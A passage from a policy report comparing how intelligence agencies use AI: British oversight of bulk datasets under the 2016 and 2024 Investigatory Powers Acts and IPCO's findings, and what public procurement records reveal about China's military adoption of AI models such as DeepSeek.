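| Storage and use | Special secure system, with a recorded reason for examining the data | Simpler standards, set out in a code of practice |
| Renewal | Every six months at first | Every twelve months |

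Because the articles come from abroad, GCHQ would have up to six months under the 2016 rules to examine them and apply for a warrant. If staff found private information, such as details of a politician's family life, they might not be able to use an existing warrant for a class of datasets. They would then have to describe this dataset in detail and explain why it needed its own warrant. After the minister and a judge had approved the warrant, engineers would have to load the articles onto a system built to meet the Act's requirements, and a commercial partner's staff might not have the clearance to use it.

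Under the 2024 rules, an official would note that professional editors had published the articles and that many people had read them. If a judge had already approved a category for published news, GCHQ could start training as soon as its own authorisation was signed. If not, a judge would have to decide whether the articles belonged in the low-privacy group. Anderson expected this to take a few days, and GCHQ may hold the data in the meantime.

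The harder case is a model that translates newspapers well but misunderstands ordinary speech. An engineer suggests adding two million posts from a public forum where Iranians discuss depression, many of them under their real names. Anyone can read the forum, but the subject is sensitive, no editor has checked the posts, and the writers probably expect only other sufferers to be interested. GCHQ should seek an ordinary warrant for them. If it instead filed them under a broad category such as "published text", no judge would see that decision beforehand and an inspector would have to find the mistake later, so the wording of the categories matters more than any single approval.

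### Judges, inspectors and technical advisers

IPCO approves surveillance in advance and inspects it afterwards. In October 2024 it cut the number of Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13 and the days each works from 90 to 80 a year. This reduced their combined working days by 23%, from 1,350 to 1,040 a year. IPCO said this would not affect its service on authorisations. Its budget for 2025–26 also fell by about 4%, to £15.31 million, and it warned that further cuts could make inspections shallower or less frequent.

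IPCO's inspectors made 393 visits in 2024. Only 36 were to the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence, since IPCO oversees about 600 public bodies, including police forces, prisons and local councils. Leveson sent his report on 2024 to the prime minister in July 2025, and the government published it that December. By then, developers had replaced many of the AI models in use at the start of 2024.

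The 2016 Act also created a Technology Advisory Panel to tell the Commissioner how technology is changing and how the agencies could intrude less on privacy. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist who works on AI, chairs the six-member panel. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes it as a mix of academics, former spies and technical experts. The former spies know what to check, though they may also share some of the agencies' assumptions. One member, John Davies, was also on Anderson's review team, so he now advises the Commissioner on rules he helped shape.

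In spring 2025 the panel published a framework for assessing whether a use of AI is proportionate, meaning its benefits justify the intrusion (IPCO, 2025). American overseers have no equivalent standing panel.

### What the Commissioner found

In 2024, IPCO defined which uses of AI it would examine, including tools that analyse intercepted data and tools that help staff write warrant applications. The second kind matters because a judge reads the application to learn why the surveillance is necessary, and a model can produce a persuasive reason for almost anything. IPCO also covers AI features inside ordinary office software, so an agency can't avoid inspection by calling its tool an office assistant. Inspectors now use these definitions on their visits, but the 2024 report doesn't describe any AI tool they had tested.

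Shortly before the new data rules began, the agencies showed IPCO draft applications for whole categories of data, and IPCO raised concerns about how they had defined the categories. It did not publish the drafts, so outsiders can't tell how broad the categories were.

It also discussed machine learning at length with the agencies. A draft code of practice from the Home Office, the interior ministry, suggested that using data to build and test models could be relevant when deciding whether people expected privacy. IPCO agreed that the purpose matters but warned that it could count against the agency. Using a collection of holiday videos posted publicly to train a model to recognise rifles might be fairly harmless, but using the same videos to train a model to recognise the people in them, or guess their religion, would be more intrusive.

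IPCO foresaw a problem with auditing how agencies use datasets held by others. An agency may know little about what such a dataset contains, and it will not want to leave a record of its searches on somebody else's computer, so an inspector may have no log to check.

The report for 2025, published in October 2026, was more critical of GCHQ. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reported that GCHQ had lost track of memory sticks, hard drives and other portable media, some of which may contain intercepted data. The agency called this a record-keeping failure and said it had dealt with the findings.

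GCHQ had also wrongly linked members of the public to terrorism. An unusual internet application made GCHQ's method of finding new suspects unreliable, and on five occasions officers stopped people at ports or airports, detained them and copied their devices. IPCO accepted that GCHQ could not have foreseen the fault. An AI tool could fail in the same way on a larger scale, though nobody has suggested that AI caused this fault. A judge who approves a dataset in advance is unlikely to prevent such a mistake, because the method can be wrong even when the data is lawful.

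Judges and inspectors also depend on the agencies to tell them the truth. In July 2026 IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) announced the results of an inquiry into false evidence MI5 had given courts about a neo-Nazi informer. The inquiry found systemic failures, and the government said it would tighten oversight of MI5, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). Ministers can withhold information too. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to show the Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The Commissioner did not get them until September 2024.

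### Can public information be private?

The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International opposed any weakening of the 2016 rules, which they already considered too weak. The government argued partly that nobody in 2016 had foreseen how much data there would be or how easily computers could analyse it. Privacy International (2023) replied that the reports behind the 2016 Act, including one by Anderson, had discussed big data and machine learning at length. Anderson conceded that most of the trends had been predictable.

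That weakens the government's explanation but not its practical argument, because a rule can work badly even if its makers knew what was coming. Police forces, companies and other departments could use public datasets without these warrants, so an agency that needed three months to get the same data was at a disadvantage. Anderson told the House of Lords in July 2023 that those who protect the country must be able to use AI within limits set by Parliament (*Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2023). He considered the change relatively minor because it covered a small share of the datasets and kept a judge involved.

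The campaigners have a stronger argument about combining data. A person's name in a school newsletter, a race result and a photograph of a protest may each be harmless. An AI system that joins millions of such details could reveal where that person lives, whom they meet and what they believe, even if they published none of that. An intelligence agency can also combine public data with intercepted messages, which an ordinary company can't do. The 2024 Act tells officials to consider the privacy of each dataset, so a judge could reasonably approve the datasets containing all three details without ever considering what they reveal together.

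Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* complained that the drafts left too much room for arbitrary decisions. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank usually friendlier to the use of data, had a similar worry and asked for better examples of how officials should apply the privacy factors. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026), published in November, went further and called for bans on some uses of AI, especially in automated decisions. It had to rely partly on guesses about what the agencies do, but its legal point doesn't depend on them. The Act controls how agencies keep and examine a dataset but has far fewer rules about a model trained on it, and GCHQ could still be using such a model years after deleting the articles.

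Ministers say the existing oversight works. When he presented IPCO's 2024 report, the prime minister described it as positive about how public bodies had used their powers (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In November 2026, Dan Jarvis, the security minister, again defended the powers as a support for public safety (EconoTimes, *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears*, 2026). The 2024 report supports the prime minister on general compliance, but it covers less than three months of the new data rules.

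Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is less content. In its *Press notice annual report 2023-2025* (2025), it welcomed the "first signs of action" on what it called the long-standing inadequacy of its resources and remit. The committee worked on the 2024 bill and can request secret briefings, so it is the obvious body to find out whether the change worked. It could ask MI5 for an up-to-date figure to compare with Anderson's three months, and for the number of datasets that inspectors have moved back to the stricter rules.

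### Legislation before wider use

In Britain, the Home Office published its case for change in February 2023, Anderson's review came out that June, and the new rules took effect in October 2024. Before the agencies got the lighter rules, campaigners could object to them and Parliament could amend them. In the United States, by contrast, NSPM-11 replaced the previous rules on the day President Trump signed it.

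In Britain, practice sometimes came before legislation. The agencies had kept bulk datasets in secret for decades before Parliament legislated in 2016, and were already training models on such datasets before 2023. From October 2024, the Home Office also encouraged public authorities to follow the draft codes of practice, although it was still consulting on them and Parliament had not yet approved them. Leveson raised concerns about this but accepted that the Home Office had strong operational reasons.

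The British law also covers information that American agencies can buy with little outside control. If MI5 bought the location records of a million phones, it would need a minister's warrant and a judge's approval to keep them, because the 2016 Act applies regardless of how an agency obtained the data. The Act also protects people in a dataset whatever their nationality. Anderson found that American defence intelligence agencies had broad freedom to use public information without external review.

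But a statute takes longer to change when it goes wrong. The agencies had complained about the 2016 rules for years before Parliament relaxed them. The 2024 Act may become outdated sooner, since Anderson expected AI to help make a completely new law necessary for the 2030s. He suggested that such a law might have to focus less on how agencies acquire and keep bulk data and more on what their software does with it.

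## China: what is known about its intelligence reorganisation

American officials often cite China's progress as a reason to move faster. A CIA official used it to defend the agency's new purchasing process, and the NSA is planning a mission centre for China. In NSPM-11, which the White House published in June, President Trump wrote that competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He did not name China or give evidence.

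Most of the public evidence about China comes from its military, which publishes patents, research papers and requests for suppliers. These documents show a lot about what the military wants from AI but very little about how well the tools work.

### The 2024 military reorganisation

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have reorganised their information units twice in less than nine years. In December 2015 Xi Jinping, the Communist Party leader and chair of the PLA's high command, the Central Military Commission, created the Strategic Support Force. It combined space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. According to the Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025), the force also absorbed the Third Department, which had handled espionage and technical reconnaissance in cyberspace.

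On 19 April 2024 Xi Jinping dissolved the Strategic Support Force. Its space and cyber branches became the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, and he created an Information Support Force to run the PLA's networks. All three now report directly to the Central Military Commission.

The Cyberspace Force probably does most of the intelligence work. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025) lists technical reconnaissance among the force's duties, along with cyber and electronic warfare and influence operations. The force's nearest American equivalent is the NSA and Cyber Command together. The Strategist's *‘Four services and four arms’ lifts CCP control over information warfare* describes the Information Support Force's job as communications rather than intelligence. If the Cyberspace Force intercepted a message from an American ship,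 the Information Support Force would run the network that carried the report to a commander.

The PLA never explained why Xi abolished the Strategic Support Force. The Jamestown Foundation's *Planned Obsolescence* suggests that it was a temporary home for space and cyber units until they could stand alone. Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, thinks the force had become an unnecessary layer of management. Its space and cyber units had continued to work separately, and its leaders may have failed to warn Xi about the spy balloon that the United States shot down in February 2023. Wuthnow's explanation is more convincing, because Xi had spoken of the force in 2015 as if he expected it to last.

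Neither explanation for the 2024 reorganisation has much to do with AI. Wuthnow expects the Information Support Force to push for AI that helps commanders make decisions, but its main tasks are to connect incompatible systems and protect them from attack. The reorganisation is therefore weak evidence that China has rebuilt its intelligence services around AI.

### The Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence agency. It spies abroad, catches foreign spies and watches for political threats at home. The United States divides this work mainly between the CIA and the FBI. The ministry's provincial bureaus run many of its operations, and some use private hackers. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so a Chinese AI company that refused to help the ministry would have far less legal protection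 than Anthropic had against the Pentagon.

In January 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Sichuan company over Salt Typhoon, a series of break-ins at American telecommunications companies, and said that China's Ministry of State Security had strong ties to such firms. Salt Typhoon is good evidence of China's skill at hacking, but not of its use of AI. The main studies of Chinese AI purchases cover the military, so the ministry's use of AI is much harder to trace. The ministry does not appear to have announced a reorganisation around AI.

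### What the military has tried to buy

In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) examined PLA newspapers, research papers, patents, purchasing records and contractors' publications. She found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the purchasing records of the PLA and Chinese defence companies, but only three likely attempts to buy it for intelligence work. One buyer wanted a model that could answer questions and write reports using news sites and social media. A shipbuilding institute wanted tools for scientific intelligence, probably using OpenAI's technology. The third request was for a system to detect disease outbreaks. Another fifteen projects were plausible cases but were described too vaguely to confirm.

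In October 2024 a research institute belonging to Norinco, a state-owned arms company, applied to patent a model trained on intelligence from human agents, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, weapons data and public sources. The institute claimed the model could help at every step of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation. Military researchers also proposed models to turn English-language websites into Chinese news briefs, and others to process satellite images.

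*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a much larger sample of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and an OpenAI model to select the documents, had the model translate them, and reviewed a large subset by hand. The PLA wanted AI to translate Ukrainian documents, recognise leaders' voices in recordings, predict political unrest and combine sensor data to track ships. One request was for a library of material for deepfakes (faked images, video and audio), drawn from sources in at least ten languages.

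Many of the contracts were small and had to be finished within three to six months. The CSET researchers took this as a sign of rapid experimentation and another reason for the Pentagon to reform its purchasing. Comparing these deadlines with the CIA's six-month goal doesn't show which country is faster, because the CIA's goal also covers the steps before a contract, while the Chinese deadlines often start only when the contract is signed.

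The CSET study also excludes classified purchases and does not count requests by purpose, so nobody can work out what share was for intelligence. The documents are no longer online, and the study does not give references to them. It also overlaps with Haver's, since both describe what seems to be the same request for a system to detect "early signs and related signals" of infectious disease.

### The rush to DeepSeek

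In early 2025 Chinese military buyers began asking for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Haver found more than 150 references to them in purchasing records by late May, though some were to the same documents. In October the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of separate documents over six months. Reuters said in a report carried by BusinessWorld that it had seen a dozen tenders, or requests for bids, naming DeepSeek, but could not verify all those in Jamestown's study.

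These are small numbers for a purchasing site that publishes about 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, 90 notices about DeepSeek in six months would be one in 50,000. But one contract could supply a model to many units, and secret purchases would not appear on the site.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory in April 2026, went further than the February study. It concluded from three years of purchasing documents that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models, and announced a fuller study. The documents included requests to deploy models, which are stronger evidence than requests for research because the buyer expects to install something, but they don't establish that anyone used the models. In February, Probasco and colleagues had written that they could not tell whether the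 requests led to workable products that the PLA adopted.

### From purchase to use

Companies claim more than the purchasing records support. TRS, a Chinese data company, reported that customers for its open-source intelligence model included several defence departments and two military universities. Haver thinks the PLA is probably using the model, but warns that sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

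Another Chinese firm, Jing'an, claimed to have located more than 100 American warships and recorded over 100,000 military movements within days in early 2026. American officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they doubted Chinese firms could penetrate US forces' stealth communications. One said the intent was worrying even if the capability did not exist yet. Many ships and aircraft broadcast their positions publicly, so a large count of movements doesn't prove the company found anything secret.

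The clearest public evidence of actual use comes from OpenAI. In June 2025, it described a Chinese operation that used its tools and combined influence with intelligence gathering, according to FDD's *New Report Shows How China Uses AI to Augment its Online Intelligence* (2025). OpenAI ran the model, so it could see what the users asked for, but not what intelligence they gained. A Chinese intelligence service that ran DeepSeek on its own computers would leave no such record with an American company, so there may be many more cases.

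| Evidence | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | Norinco's intelligence model | Engineers designed a method |
| Tender | Disease warning system | A buyer wanted the product |
| Bidding result | A Beijing company came first for that system | The buyer probably had a supplier |
| Seller's claim | TRS's list of military customers | The PLA may have received the model |
| Supplier's observation | OpenAI's report on a Chinese operation | People used the tool, with unknown benefit |

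### Chinese doubts about the models

Chinese military researchers have written openly about generative AI's faults. In November 2023 a group at the PLA's Academy of Military Science warned that generative AI handled uncertain and biased information badly, and that rivals could use it to produce fake technical documents. In June 2024 researchers from the academy and two civilian universities described an intelligence model they had built from Meta's Llama. They wrote that existing language models produced too much false information to be suitable for direct use in open-source intelligence.

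DeepSeek has not ended these doubts. Jamestown found military and defence researchers who reported that DeepSeek's models sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and that some tests were too small to be statistically reliable. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, found that many PLA decision-makers were starting to see major obstacles and new weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

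Some of the criticisms concern models that developers have since replaced, but the proposed precautions are still sensible. The 2023 group wanted the military to introduce AI gradually, evaluate the results, combine human and machine work, and make AI-written material traceable to its sources. There is no good public evidence of whether intelligence units follow these researchers' recommendations.

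Politics may make the models less reliable. Researchers at China's main police university worried that ChatGPT would bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. Haver sees a greater danger in models trained to fit the party's ideology, because pressure to conform reportedly already distorts Chinese intelligence. If analysts had spent ten years describing every American naval exercise as preparation for an attack, a model trained on their reports would probably describe the next exercise the same way, and Chinese leaders might overreact.

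### Party discipline and internal inspection

The Communist Party supervises the PLA from within. Party organisations and political officers work alongside commanders, and the Central Military Commission has a Discipline Inspection Commission to investigate corruption and other misconduct. Xi gave inspectors and auditors more independence from the officers they examine, but they still answer to the party leadership.

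These inspectors can be powerful. The Pentagon counted eight of the 42 military members chosen for the party's Central Committee in October 2022 who had lost their posts or come under investigation. Corruption inquiries can also indirectly improve technology, because an officer who takes bribes may buy equipment that doesn't work. In March 2024 He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, criticised poor equipment and false reports to the military's leaders. A year later the authorities reportedly detained him, and officials left a question about his absence out of a press conference transcript.

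An inspector looking for bribery or disloyalty could easily miss a bad translation model that an honest officer bought. Fear of a purge may also discourage officers from admitting that an expensive model has failed. Wuthnow doubts that the commission can supervise its new forces closely, because Xi has many other duties and its members lack technical expertise.

Independent oversight requires someone who can examine an agency and report findings its leaders dislike. The American surveillance court has refused FBI requests, and Britain's commissioner published GCHQ's failure to keep track of its storage devices. The Communist Party leads China's courts and legislators, and they have no comparable independence. The Pentagon concluded that the party was unable or unwilling to let independent bodies investigate corruption in the military. The party is even less likely to let them investigate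 an intelligence agency's AI model.

### Does China have "little regard" for oversight?

The People's Liberation Army asked for cameras that recognise people wearing masks, tools that recover deleted data from phones, and portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet. Some of the phone tools may be for monitoring the army's own staff. Chinese police are also testing DeepSeek in video surveillance to predict trouble, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

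The evidence on human oversight of AI is thinner and more mixed. PLA researchers recommend that people check the models' work, and the Chinese government has affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants AI to support decisions partly because it distrusts its officers' judgment. An officer may hesitate to overrule software that his superiors trust more than his judgment.

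Trump may have had secret evidence for his statement. In the same memorandum, he told the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including how other countries govern it. The congressional intelligence committees could ask which findings support the statement.

American safeguards aren't a mistake even if China is careless. An intelligence service that skips testing may get a tool sooner and then mislead its own leaders with it. China's many small contracts are a good argument for buying prototypes quickly, but not for dropping inspections after a tool is in use. An inspector general can check 1,000 machine translations the month after they are produced without delaying the work.

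Getting the required approval for a search or wiretap takes time. To show that this delay gives China an important advantage, American officials would need cases in which they lost useful intelligence because they had to wait for approval. Evidence that the PLA is buying language models doesn't settle that question.

Chinese researchers also study American projects. In May 2024, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science described a Pentagon programme that used generative AI to collect and analyse open-source intelligence. If officials in each country treat the other's purchases as proof of progress, both may hurry to match tools that don't work very well.
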